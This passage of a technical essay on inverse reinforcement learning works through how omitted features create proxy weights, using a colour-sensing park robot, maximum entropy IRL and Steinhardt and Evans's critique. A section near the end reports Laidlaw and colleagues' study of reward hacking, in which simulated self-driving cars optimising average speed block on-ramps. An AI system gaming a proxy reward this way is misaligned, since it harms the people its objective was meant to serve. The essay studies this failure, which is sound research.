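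*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that several policies can match the demonstrator equally well. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this ambiguity does not matter when the list of features is complete. If a feature is missing, however, the policies' true values can differ widely. All the policies in this table take grey paths exactly 80.5 per cent of the time.

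| Policy | Share of firm paths | Average true reward | Loss relative to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 88.1% | 1.76 | 0 |
| Firm paths only | 100% | 2.00 | −0.24 |
| Abbeel and Ng's mixture, always-grey part on a firm path | 80.5% | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| Abbeel and Ng's mixture, always-grey part spread over all grey paths | 74.4% | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| Abbeel and Ng's mixture, always-grey part on a soft path | 19.5% | 0.39 | 1.37 |
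| Soft paths only | 0% | 0 | 1.76 |

The share of firm paths can take any value from 0 to 100 per cent. A policy that never takes a firm path takes the five soft grey paths on 80.5 per cent of crossings and soft paths of other colours on the rest. The three mixtures in the table come from the same run of the algorithm and differ only in how the planner breaks ties. All 50 grey paths are optimal for a robot that has a positive weight on grey and no weight on any other feature. A planner that returns the first optimal path on its list might return a soft one every time.

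*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes Abbeel and Ng's method as minimising the largest gap between learner and demonstrator under any reward that is linear in the listed features and has weights of limited size. In the park, a perfect match reduces the gap to zero for every reward based on colour, but it does not guarantee a small gap for a reward based on firmness.

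Abbeel and Ng's 2004 experiments could not have exposed this loss. In the first, an agent moved around a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 blocks, with one feature for each block. They generated the true reward as a weighted sum of those 64 features, so the assumption held by construction. In the second, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated each style using 15 features. In the style that put avoiding collisions first, the demonstrator spent 59.8 per cent of the time in the right lane and the learned policy spent 60.4 per cent. They never specified a true reward for driving, so they could not measure the policy's performance on it.

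The driving features also omitted lane changes, although Abbeel and Ng's introduction includes "not changing lanes too often" among the things that drivers weigh up. The 15 features recorded which lane the car was in and the distance to the closest car in that lane. A car that weaves constantly can spend the same share of its time in each lane as one that rarely changes lanes. If the demonstrator had disliked changing lanes, the loss would have been the strength of that dislike times the number of extra changes.

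Showing the learner better behaviour doesn't necessarily help. In the row of five cells that Haug and colleagues describe, a learner that watches the best policy may copy either that policy or its mirror image, for a long-run average reward of 0.75 or −0.75 per step. If the teacher deliberately demonstrates a worse policy, alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner's average is either 0.25 or −0.25, which is a better worst case.

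### When matching is enough

Matching the observed features also matches the omitted one if the omitted feature's expectation is a linear function of theirs, $U(\pi) = c + d\cdot\mu(\pi)$, with the same $c$ and $d$ for every policy the learner could adopt. Two policies with the same $\mu$ then have the same $U$, and the loss is zero. This would hold in a park where every grey path was firm and every other path soft. The true reward would then be a weighted sum of the observed features plus a constant, and $v\,d$ would be exactly the omitted-variable bias.

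The relationship between an omitted feature and its proxy doesn't have to hold in each state, because only totals over a trajectory matter. For example, no point on a walker's route is both uphill and downhill, but on a round trip she descends exactly as many metres as she climbs. A learner that counts metres climbed therefore loses nothing by ignoring metres descended, as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

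A perfect correlation in the demonstrations does not satisfy the condition. If the person took only firm grey paths, colour and firmness would coincide on every recorded crossing, but the robot could still take one of the five soft grey paths. The condition can also fail when the omitted feature is a function of an observed one. A driver who holds a steady 50 kilometres per hour has the same average speed as one who spends half the time at 20 and half at 80, but they receive different rewards if the true reward depends on the square of speed. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem for the distance to the next car by giving each of ten distances its own feature, so that a weighted sum could represent any function of those distances.

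A weaker condition concerns how the learner chooses between options its reward ranks equally. The robot's reward does not distinguish soft grey paths from firm ones, so if the planner spreads its choices evenly among paths of the same colour, the robot uses firm and soft paths of each colour in the same proportions as the park contains them. It is then on firm ground on 90 per cent of its grey crossings and 10 per cent of the others. Its overall share of firm crossings is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.805 = 0.744$, where 0.8 is the projection coefficient $\delta$.

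Even so, the robot crosses on firm ground less often than the demonstrator, who does so in 88.1 per cent of crossings. The demonstrator deliberately picks firm paths within each colour, so 98.5 per cent of the demonstrator's grey crossings and 45.1 per cent of the others are on firm ground. An even spread reproduces only the part of this preference that colour can predict. The loss of 0.27 per crossing is $v$ times the demonstrator's average residual $r$ from the regression of firmness on colour.

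With an even spread, a robot that ignored the 80.5 per cent and always took grey paths would be on firm ground 90 per cent of the time. This is slightly more often than the demonstrator, because the demonstrator chooses somewhat erratically. Syed and Schapire's method would produce the robot's behaviour because it allows only non-negative weights that add up to 1. With a single feature, the weight on grey must be 1, so the best policy always takes a grey path.

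But the even spread comes from the planner, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does not require it. A designer might add a small penalty for battery use, and the soft grey paths might happen to be the shortest. The robot would then take them on every grey crossing and still match the demonstrator's share of grey paths. In 2008, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning made the even spread part of its model of how the demonstrator chooses, which also gives grey a definite weight.

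## The size of the proxy weight under maximum entropy, from 2008

Feature matching allows many policies and does not determine the weight on grey. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) removed this ambiguity by assigning a probability to every trajectory. The weight on grey then has a definite value, and one can calculate how much of it is proxy weight.

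### A probability for every trajectory

Let $\phi(\zeta)$ be the vector of observed feature totals along a trajectory $\zeta$, and $\theta$ any candidate set of weights. The model is

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\zeta)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\zeta')}$$

The sum $Z(\theta)$ runs over all available trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. Ziebart and colleagues derived this formula by finding the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and any less even distribution would favour some trajectories without a basis in the listed features.

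Maximum entropy spreads probability evenly over equally good whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three such paths between two points, where two of the paths share their first step. A model in which the agent chooses one action at a time gives the separate path 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, while maximum entropy gives each path a third.

The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Write $E_D$ for averages over the demonstrator's trajectories and $E_\theta$ for averages under the model. The average log-probability of a demonstration, and its slope as the weights change, are

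$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot E_D[\phi] - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = E_D[\phi] - E_\theta[\phi]$$

If the demonstrator is on grey paths more often than the model predicts, the slope is positive and the learner raises the weight on grey until the two averages agree. In an environment without random transitions, $L$ has a single peak, so the answer is unique unless some weighted sum of the features is the same for every trajectory. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes the weights as Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the solution. The weight on grey is therefore the value that makes the model's share of grey crossings match the demonstrator's, regardless of why the demonstrator took grey paths.

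Listing every trajectory to calculate $E_\theta[\phi]$ is impossible in a large environment, so Ziebart and colleagues used a recursion that works backwards from the possible end states and then forwards from the start. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that this algorithm gives wrong feature expectations in some environments with random transitions, for example where every action leads to every state with equal probability and the states have different rewards. These errors also shift the learned weights, because the learner compares these expectations with the demonstrator's. In the park, each crossing is one choice among 100 paths, so a direct sum is enough.

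They applied the method to taxi routes in Pittsburgh, recording 25 drivers for 12 weeks over more than 100,000 miles. They described each route with 22 features, which gave the miles on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other costs. Safety and stress were not features, so the learned cost of a hard left turn has to stand in for any risk and annoyance such turns bring. The model also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which penalises routes with many short roads. Some of that cost may stand in for traffic lights, which the features did not count.

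### The omitted feature's share of the weight

Suppose that the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy rule with the true reward $w\cdot\phi(\zeta) + v\,u(\zeta)$, while the learner has only $\phi$. With unlimited demonstrations the learned weights $\hat{w}$ satisfy

$$E_{\hat{w},\,0}[\phi] = E_{w,\,v}[\phi]$$

where the two subscripts are the weights on $\phi$ and on $u$. If $v$ is zero, the solution is $\hat{w} = w$. Now let $v$ be small. The model belongs to the exponential family, as Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, point out. In that family, raising the weight on one feature by a small amount changes the average of any other by that amount times the covariance of the two. The right-hand side therefore moves by $C_{\phi u}\,v$, where $C_{\phi u}$ contains the covariances between the observed features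 and the omitted one. The left-hand side moves by $C_{\phi\phi}(\hat{w}-w)$, where $C_{\phi\phi}$ is the covariance matrix of the observed features. Setting the two equal gives

$$\hat{w} \approx w + v\,C_{\phi\phi}^{-1}C_{\phi u}$$

The product $C_{\phi\phi}^{-1}C_{\phi u}$ is the projection coefficient $\delta$, now calculated with trajectories as the data points, so the proxy weight is $v\delta$ to first order, as in a regression. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, derive the same expression for maximum entropy models of neurons, where the omitted terms are interactions between a neuron's inputs. They do not discuss rewards or trajectories, so the translation above and the park calculations below are not theirs.

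The covariances are calculated over all the trajectories the model allows, not over the demonstrations, with each trajectory counted in proportion to $e^{w\cdot\phi}$, its probability when $v$ is zero. In the park $w$ is zero, so all 100 paths count equally and $\delta$ is 0.8. The recorded crossings would give a $\delta$ of only 0.534, because the person seeks out firm paths of either colour. Using that value would predict a proxy weight of 1.07, which is much too low. If the person took only firm paths, firmness would not vary in the record and the estimate would be zero, yet 90 per cent of crossings would be on grey paths and the robot would give grey a weight of 2.20.

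The list of possible trajectories matters for the same reason. Ziebart and colleagues restricted their model to a class of "reasonably good paths", mainly for speed, and any such restriction can change the covariances. A wrong list can also create weight by itself. If the robot's map of the park still showed 50 non-grey paths that had since closed, the robot would infer that walkers were avoiding them, and its weight on grey would be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

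The trajectory totals of two features can correlate even if the features are independent within each step. Suppose that the available walks average 20 steps, with a standard deviation of 4, and that each step is grey with probability one half and, independently, firm with probability one half. Longer walks tend to contain more steps of both kinds, so the totals have a covariance of 4. The grey total has a variance of 9, so $\delta$ is 4/9, or about 0.44. Adding a feature for length would move the proxy weight from grey to length, at $v/2$ per step.

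For environments with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies each trajectory's probability by the probability of its transitions. The later maximum causal entropy method avoids this approximation. The first-order formula has the same form under that method, but its covariances include only variation from the agent's choices, not from random transitions.

### When the formula is exact

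Grouping the available trajectories by their observed features gives a more direct check on the approximation. The demonstrator chooses a group with probability proportional to the group's size times $e^{w\cdot\phi}M(\phi)$, where $M(\phi)$ is the average of $e^{vu}$ within the group. For the learner, the probability is proportional to the group's size times $e^{\hat{w}\cdot\phi}$. If $\log M(\phi)$ is a straight line in $\phi$, the learner can match the demonstrator's probabilities exactly, and the slope is the proxy weight, however large $v$ is.

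This happens when $u = \delta_0 + \delta\cdot\phi + r$ and the remainder $r$ is independent of $\phi$ among the available trajectories. Then

$$\log M(\phi) = v\,\delta_0 + v\,\delta\cdot\phi + \log E[e^{vr}]$$

and the last term is the same for every group. The proxy weight is exactly $v\delta$. Jointly normal features are the standard case, because a remainder that is uncorrelated with normal features, and jointly normal with them, is also independent of them. The result also follows from the way exponential weighting acts on a normal distribution, which is to shift its mean by the covariance matrix times the weights and leave its spread unchanged. The demonstrator's average of $\phi$ shifts by $C_{\phi\phi}w + C_{\phi u}v$ and the learner's by $C_{\phi\phi}\hat{w}$, so equating them gives the formula again without any approximation.

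Feature totals over a long trajectory are sums of many small contributions, so their distribution may be close to normal near the middle of its range. A large $v$ pushes the demonstrator towards extreme values of $u$, where the normal approximation is usually least accurate.

If there is no remainder, $u$ is a weighted sum of the observed features plus a constant. Safaai and Sabatini call this exact absorption. The learner's model then fits perfectly although it lacks the feature, and observations from the same set of trajectories cannot distinguish it from a model that includes the feature. Their example is a neuron that responds to the joint activity of two inputs, recorded along with a third input that is active exactly when both of the others are.

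### The robot's weight on grey

Firmness in the park is either 0 or 1, so the remainder is not independent of colour and the formula is approximate. The exact value comes from the group averages. On grey paths, nine in ten of which are firm, $M$ is $0.9e^2 + 0.1 = 6.75$. On the others it is $0.1e^2 + 0.9 = 1.64$. The robot's weight is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\hat{w} = \log\frac{0.9e^2+0.1}{0.1e^2+0.9} \approx 1.416$$

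The first-order value, $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, uses the average rewards of the two groups, 1.8 and 0.2. The person's choices depend instead on averages of $e^{vu}$, which are dominated by the best paths in each group. The five firm non-grey paths therefore attract disproportionately many crossings. The five soft grey paths reduce that group's crossings only slightly, because walkers who avoid them have 45 good grey paths left. Both effects make the gap between the groups smaller than it would be if choices depended on the ordinary averages.

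The error grows with the strength of the person's preference:

| True weight on firmness | First-order weight on grey | Exact weight on grey | Demonstrator on firm ground | Robot on firm ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.397 | 62.2% | 57.8% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.776 | 73.1% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.416 | 88.1% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 3.20 | 2.047 | 98.2% | 80.8% |

For a preference of 1 or less, the first-order value is within about 3 per cent of the exact one. For very strong preferences, the exact weight levels off at 2.20 because the person's share of grey crossings cannot exceed 90 per cent.

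The first-order value can also be too low. Suppose that half the paths have lamps, independently of colour, and the person assigns a reward of 2 to paths that are both grey and lit and 0 to all others. If the robot's reward function has a feature for colour and a feature for lamps but none for the combination, the first-order weight on each feature is 1. The exact weights are both 1.43, so the robot assigns a lit grey path a reward of 2.87 instead of 2.

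### Success in the park where the robot learned

The robot can also use the maximum entropy model as a policy, choosing paths with the probabilities it has learned. It is then equally likely to take any path of a given colour, so it crosses on firm ground 74.4 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier. The demonstrator does so 88.1 per cent of the time, and a person with no preferences 50 per cent.

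For every preference strength in the table, the robot achieves 64 per cent of the demonstrator's improvement over random choice. This is the square of the correlation between colour and firmness, which is also the share of variance that colour explained in the regression. The correlation enters once when the robot infers a preference for grey from a person who prefers firm ground, and again when it finds firm ground by choosing grey.

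Designers often instead compute a policy that maximises the learned reward. A robot following that policy always takes a grey path, and if it chooses evenly among them it is on firm ground 90 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the person who taught it. A designer who compared the two would conclude that the robot had learned the task and become slightly better at it than its teacher. However, any positive weight on grey produces the same behaviour, so the designer can infer little about the learned weight from the 90 per cent figure.

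The size of the weight starts to matter when the robot has to trade grey off against something else. If longer paths carry a penalty, the robot will accept up to 1.416 units of extra penalty to be on a grey path. Grey paths in this park have an average true benefit of 1.6 over other paths, so the robot's trade-off is close to the one a well-informed designer would choose for a robot that could see only colour.

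The robot also appears to succeed on prediction tests. After enough demonstrations, it predicts the share of grey crossings almost perfectly, including for crossings that the designer held out of training. Ziebart and colleagues tested their taxi model on held-out trips, and its most likely routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the routes drivers took, against 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The test trips came from the same drivers and roads as the training trips, so a weight that stood in for risk or traffic lights would have improved the predictions as much as a correct one.

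Overall fit, such as the probability the model assigns to the recorded trajectories, cannot settle the matter either. Safaai and Sabatini show that, to leading order, the gap in fit between the true model and the best restricted one depends only on the remainder $r$, the part the included features cannot reproduce. For a single omitted feature, the gap is $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2\operatorname{var}(r)$. A stronger correlation between colour and firmness makes $r$ smaller, so the fit improves while the proxy weight grows.

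### No bias, a reversed sign and several proxies

An observed feature keeps its correct weight if the average of $e^{vu}$ is the same in every group. This holds for any $v$ if $u$ is independent of the observed features among the available trajectories. Zero correlation isn't enough. Suppose the person cares about scenery instead of firmness, with a weight of 2. Every grey path scores 0 for scenery, half of the others score 1, and the rest score −1. Colour and scenery are uncorrelated, so the first-order proxy weight is zero. But the person mostly takes the non-grey paths that score 1, so only 21 per cent of crossings are on grey, and the robot gives grey a weight of −1.33.

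As in a regression, the learned weight can have the opposite sign from the true preference. With a single yes-or-no feature, the proxy weight adds to the true weight, so if a person has the mild dislike of grey considered earlier, $w = -0.5$, the robot would learn a weight of 0.92. The sign reverses for any dislike of grey weaker than 1.416. The robot's behaviour in the park would still seem sensible, because the benefit of firm ground outweighs the dislike.

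Proxy weight also spreads over several observed features as it does in a regression. In the version of the park with lamps, a robot that has only the lamp feature gives it a weight of 0.63. A robot that has both the grey and lamp features gives them weights of 1.53 and −0.18. The first-order values are the regression weights, 1.75 and −0.25.

If two features are identical, such as a colour reading from the robot's camera and another from its map, the demonstrations determine only the sum of their weights. Ziebart and colleagues' training procedure acts much like a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which does not determine the split because the penalty is the same for 1.416 on one feature as for 0.708 on each. The robot would behave the same way under any split until the two readings disagreed.

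The omitted feature may be a combination of features on the list. Safaai and Sabatini simulated a neuron that responded only to the joint activity of its inputs, and fitted a model that gave each input a separate weight. When the inputs were on-or-off signals with a correlation of 0.9, this model captured about 84 per cent of the information that the correct model could recover. With normally distributed inputs it captured almost none, because the product of two such inputs, measured from their averages, is uncorrelated with either input. A reward learner with many sparse yes-or-no features, such as those that mark the presence of an object or a type of road, is closer to the case with on-or-off signals.

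### One large choice or many small ones

Omitting an independent variable shrinks the remaining weights in a logit, but in the park, omitting an independent feature did not change the weight on grey. Both results are correct, and they differ because the person in the park always chooses from the same 100 paths, while the data for a choice model usually combine decisions made from different sets of options.

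Suppose a park has 25 paths of each combination of colour and firmness, and a person has a weight of 1 on grey and 2 on firmness. Firm paths are as common among grey paths as among the others, so $e^{vu}$ has the same average in both groups and cancels. The person takes grey paths 73.1 per cent of the time, and a robot whose only feature is colour learns a weight of exactly 1 on grey.

Under maximum entropy, the number of crossings on each path follows the form of a Poisson model, which describes counts and makes the logarithm of each expected count a weighted sum. A theorem about omitting a variable from such models therefore applies here. In *Effects of omitting a covariate in Poisson models*, Petersen and Deddens (2000) proved that if the data contain every combination of two variables equally often, dropping one does not change the estimate for the other. Their example uses counts of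 poppy plants in oats under five treatments, each applied in four blocks of land. The estimated treatment effects were identical to four decimal places whether or not the model included differences between blocks. They add that the theorem fails for logistic models, even with balanced data.

The same person now crosses many small parks, each with one grey path and one that is not grey. A separate coin toss decides whether each path is firm. In a quarter of the parks only the grey path is firm, and the person takes it 95.3 per cent of the time. In another quarter only the other path is firm, and the person takes the grey one 26.9 per cent of the time. In the remaining half both paths are firm or neither is, and the person takes the grey one 73.1 per cent of the time. Overall, the person takes the grey path 67.1 per cent of the time, and a robot that pools all these choices learns a weight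 of 0.71 for grey instead of 1.

Colour and firmness are independent across the parks, but they are not balanced within any one park. Firm ground sometimes favours the grey path and sometimes the other, and these effects don't cancel, because a path that is already a clear favourite gains little from a further advantage. *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* finds that the direction of such biases depends on the shape of the function that turns the weighted sum into an expected outcome. An exponential function, as in the Poisson model, turns an independent omitted term into a constant factor, whereas averaging over such a term flattens the S-shaped curve of the logit.

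For pooled choices, the first-order formula averages the covariances within each set of options, just as Safaai and Sabatini's version averages over the states of a neuron's inputs. In the two-path parks the average covariance of colour and firmness is zero, so the formula gives no shrinkage. The shrinkage comes from terms in $v^2$, so it fades quickly as the omitted preference weakens. With a weight of 1 on firmness instead of 2, the robot's weight on grey shrinks by 10 per cent instead of 29.

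Larger sets of options also reduce the proxy weight. With ten paths in each park, five of them grey, and coin tosses again deciding firmness, the learned weight is 0.93. The reduction depends on how many options share each value of the observed feature, because the omitted feature averages out within those groups.

A large number of options may therefore not be enough for an omitted feature to average out. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, simulated 50 people who repeatedly chose to form a tie to another person, drop one or change nothing, with the same exponential rule for choice probabilities. They then fitted the model without a characteristic of each pair that was independent of everything else. The weights on returning a tie and on befriending friends of friends shrank by 22.6 and 23.7 per cent, although each choice had 50 options.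 One likely reason is that only a few of the 50 options would return an existing tie, too few for the omitted characteristic to average out. The model was also fitted only to the network before and after, not to the individual choices, and its estimated number of opportunities to choose was 43 per cent higher, which compensated for the weaker preferences.

A second experiment omitted a preference for people of the same type. Type was unrelated to the network at the start, but the two became linked as the network changed, because people of the same type tended to form ties in both directions. The weight on returning a tie rose by about an eighth, and the weight on friends of friends fell by 11.7 per cent. Shrinkage and proxy weight affected both features, and whether each weight rose or fell depended on which effect was larger.

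*Logistic regression models for aggregated data* (2019) separates the proxy weight from the rescaling caused by the omission, as the probit formula with a correlated omission does. Because of the rescaling, the sign of the correlation does not determine the direction of the total bias. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) illustrates this with an unmeasured taste for risk that raises both drinking and smoking. The estimated effect of drinking on smoking may still be too small, because the shrinkage can exceed the proxy weight.

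Ziebart and colleagues pooled taxi trips that each had their own origin, destination and set of routes, and assumed that one set of weights applied to all of them. An omitted feature unrelated to road type would still have shrunk the learned weights, by an amount that depends on how many comparable routes each trip offered. An omitted feature related to road type would have added proxy weight, but only through differences among routes between the same two points. If a whole district has both wide roads and light traffic, a driver who must cross it has no choice about either, so the trip contributes nothing to the proxy weight.

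## Why the learned reward fails when the environment changes, 2017 to 2018

The robot's weight of 1.416 on grey depends on the park as well as on the person. If the same person had given the demonstrations in a park where 45 of the 50 firm paths were not grey, the robot would have learned a weight of −1.416, even though the person has no preference about colour in either park. A robot that uses its learned weight in a new park therefore assumes that colour and firmness are related there in the same way as in the park where it learned.

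### The error in the learned reward

The error is easiest to see with the regression weights. The true reward is $w\cdot\phi + v u$, and the learned reward, including its constant, is $(w + v\delta)\cdot\phi + v\delta_0$. Subtracting the second from the first removes the terms in $w$:

$$R - \hat{R} = v\,(u - \delta_0 - \delta\cdot\phi) = v\,r$$

The error in the learned reward is $v$ times the part of the omitted feature that the observed features do not predict. In the demonstration environment, least squares makes this part as small as a weighted sum of the observed features allows. In the park, its variance is 0.09, so with $v = 2$ the average squared error is 0.36.

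Nothing keeps the remainder small elsewhere. Suppose that in the deployment environment the best line has the coefficients $\delta_0'$ and $\delta'$ and leaves a remainder $r'$. The learned reward still contains the old coefficients, so its error there is

$$R - \hat{R} = v\,\big[(\delta_0' - \delta_0) + (\delta' - \delta)\cdot\phi + r'\big]$$

The term $r'$ would remain even if the learner had fitted its weights in the new environment. The constant changes the reward of every path equally, so it does not affect which path the robot chooses. It would matter if the robot could also stay at home. The middle term does the most harm because it misvalues the observed feature by $v(\delta' - \delta)$ per unit, which can reverse the ranking of the paths. A maximum entropy learner makes the same kind of error, with a weight of 1.416 on grey instead of 1.6.

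A new environment does not always change $\delta$. If nine in ten grey paths and one in ten of the others are still firm, a park can have 20 grey paths or 80 and the average squared error stays at 0.36. The error stays the same because colour takes only two values, so a straight line passes through both group averages. With a feature that takes many values, the error can grow even if the omitted feature depends on the observed one in the same way everywhere. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, illustrates this with a straight line fitted to part of a parabola. If $u = x^2$ and the observed $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best slope is 1, while between 1 and 2 it is 3. The line from the first range predicts a $u$ of 1.83 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 4. Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model with too little data fits noise.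 More data from the same range would not improve the prediction at $x = 2$.

### The park with the colours reversed

Now suppose that the robot moves to a park where most grey paths are mud.

| | Firm ($u = 1$) | Soft ($u = 0$) | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey ($g = 1$) | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Not grey ($g = 0$) | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The projection coefficient is now −0.8. The person would still walk on firm ground 88.1 per cent of the time, because the new park has as many firm paths as the old one. The robot still takes grey paths 80.5 per cent of the time, but its share of firm crossings falls from 74.4 to 25.6 per cent, well below chance. For a robot that strictly maximises the learned reward and chooses evenly among the grey paths, that share falls from 90 to 10 per cent.

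The regression's reward still predicts 1.8 for a grey path and 0.2 for any other. It is now wrong by 1.8 on 90 paths and by 0.2 on the other ten, for an average squared error of 2.92. The remainder $r'$ accounts for 0.36 of this, as before, and the change in slope accounts for the other 2.56. Predicting 1 for every path would still give an average squared error of 1.

Other cases fall between these two parks. When 50 paths are grey and 50 are firm, how well the robot does depends only on the correlation between colour and firmness.

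| Firm paths among the 50 grey ones | Correlation | Robot on firm ground, learned probabilities | Robot on firm ground, strict maximiser | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.8 | 74.4% | 90% | 0.36 |
| 35 | 0.4 | 62.2% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.64 |
| 15 | −0.4 | 37.8% | 30% | 2.28 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 25.6% | 10% | 2.92 |

As the correlation between the proxy and the omitted feature weakens, the learned reward becomes inaccurate before it stops being useful for choosing actions. At a correlation of 0.4, the learned reward is no more accurate than a constant, but a robot that follows it still finds firm ground more often than chance. A robot that always maximises the learned reward gains the most when the correlation holds and loses the most when it reverses.

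The robot cannot detect any of this from its own reward, because both parks have 50 grey paths and the strict maximiser collects 1.416 per crossing in each.

### How correlations break

In the reversed park, the robot has the same actions and planner, and only the combinations of features in its surroundings have changed. Rain could also change these combinations in the original park if the grey paths were clay and turned soft when wet.

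New actions can break a correlation even when the surroundings stay the same. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that cannot represent the goal may conclude that the person enjoys boring tasks, because boring work and progress towards the goal coincide throughout the record. If a short-cut to the goal then becomes available, the learner will predict that the person keeps doing the boring work. If painting became possible in the park, the robot would accept a reward penalty of up to 1.416 to turn a brown path grey before crossing it.

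Finally, a robot may optimise harder than the demonstrator did and reach states that the demonstrator almost never visited. In the park described so far, harder optimisation helps, because every grey path has the same learned reward. Suppose instead that the camera measures greyness on a scale, and gives a reading of 2 for a strip of wet silt, which is one of the five soft grey paths, and 1 for the other grey paths. The person takes the silt about once in 420 crossings, and the correlation between greyness and firmness over the 100 paths is still 0.75. The robot learns a weight of 1.12 per unit of greyness. If it chooses paths with the learned probabilities, it is on firm ground 68 per cent of the time. If it maximises the learned reward, it takes the silt every time and so never walks on firm ground.

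Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based a definition on this last cause. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. When everybody drives normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the self-driving cars optimise average speed, they block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers could have stopped on a ramp too, but they hardly ever did. The true reward fell from −2.28 thousand to −57.38 thousand.

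In another environment from Laidlaw and colleagues, a simulated pandemic, the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions, which the true reward includes. Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from −12.26 to −29.57. Designers wrote both of these rewards by hand instead of inferring them from demonstrations, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a learned reward also fits the definition if it generalises well over the kind of behaviour that produced its training data.

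### Predicting behaviour and inferring values

Steinhardt and Evans discussed these failures in a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person. They were concerned with a proposal, which they attribute mainly to Stuart Russell, to use inverse reinforcement learning to teach human values to artificial agents far more powerful than any human. They explain that a learner can misread a person's available actions, information, or long-term plans, and that each mistake can put weight on the wrong feature. If the learner wrongly assumes that someone could have taken an action, it may conclude that they value avoiding it, as with the closed paths on the robot's outdated map. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has already closed, the learner may conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

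Their main argument is that training a learner only to predict recorded actions does little to make it learn the right reward. In the example of the boring task, the wrong explanation predicts the person's behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. The right explanation could reach 100, but small errors in the learner's model of the goal could push it below 99, and training for accuracy would then favour the wrong explanation.

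They consider the objection that a person who works towards a goal behaves differently in detail from one who enjoys the work, so a correct model should predict behaviour better if the learner scores its predictions finely enough. They grant that this is reasonable, but point to language modelling, where models that predict each word from the preceding ones did better than models with sentence structure, contrary to what linguists expected. The objection is harder to apply to the colour-only robot, because a record that gives only the colour of each path contains no finer detail to score.

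In the companion essay, Steinhardt considers shoppers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, in data that do not include the temperature. He expects some mixture of three effects on the model's estimate of what shoppers value. The model may put proxy weight on another variable that happens to correlate with temperature, treating it as a cause of the preference for cold drinks. It may also become less certain about people's utilities. Finally, it may shrink the weights, as in a logit, which moves the utilities of different drinks closer together so that noise explains more of the choices.

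Steinhardt proposes judging a model by how well it predicts across many situations that could occur, not only the one that supplied the data. This test would quickly reveal the robot's error in the reversed park, where the robot predicts that the person will take grey paths 80.5 per cent of the time, but the person takes them 19.5 per cent of the time. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way, because the other situations usually have not occurred.

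The joint essay is more pessimistic about whether even this would be enough to learn values. A smoker might keep smoking in a wide range of imagined circumstances, including one with a fully effective treatment, and still not value smoking. A learner that inferred he liked cigarettes would predict his choices correctly in all of them. This problem goes beyond missing features to whether choices reveal values at all. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* later reported sensitivity even to slightly wrong parameters, such as the discount rate.

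### Staying uncertain about what training could not reveal

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes the reward by hand. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. The robot's reward for lava is therefore arbitrary, and it may drive into lava when it later encounters some.

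Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and to interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the true weights, and $\tilde{\phi}$ the feature expectations of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces in training. Then

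$$P(\tilde{w}\mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde{\phi}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for every candidate $w^*$. Training contains no lava, so the lava component of $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever she writes. The robot learns nothing about the weight on lava and remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

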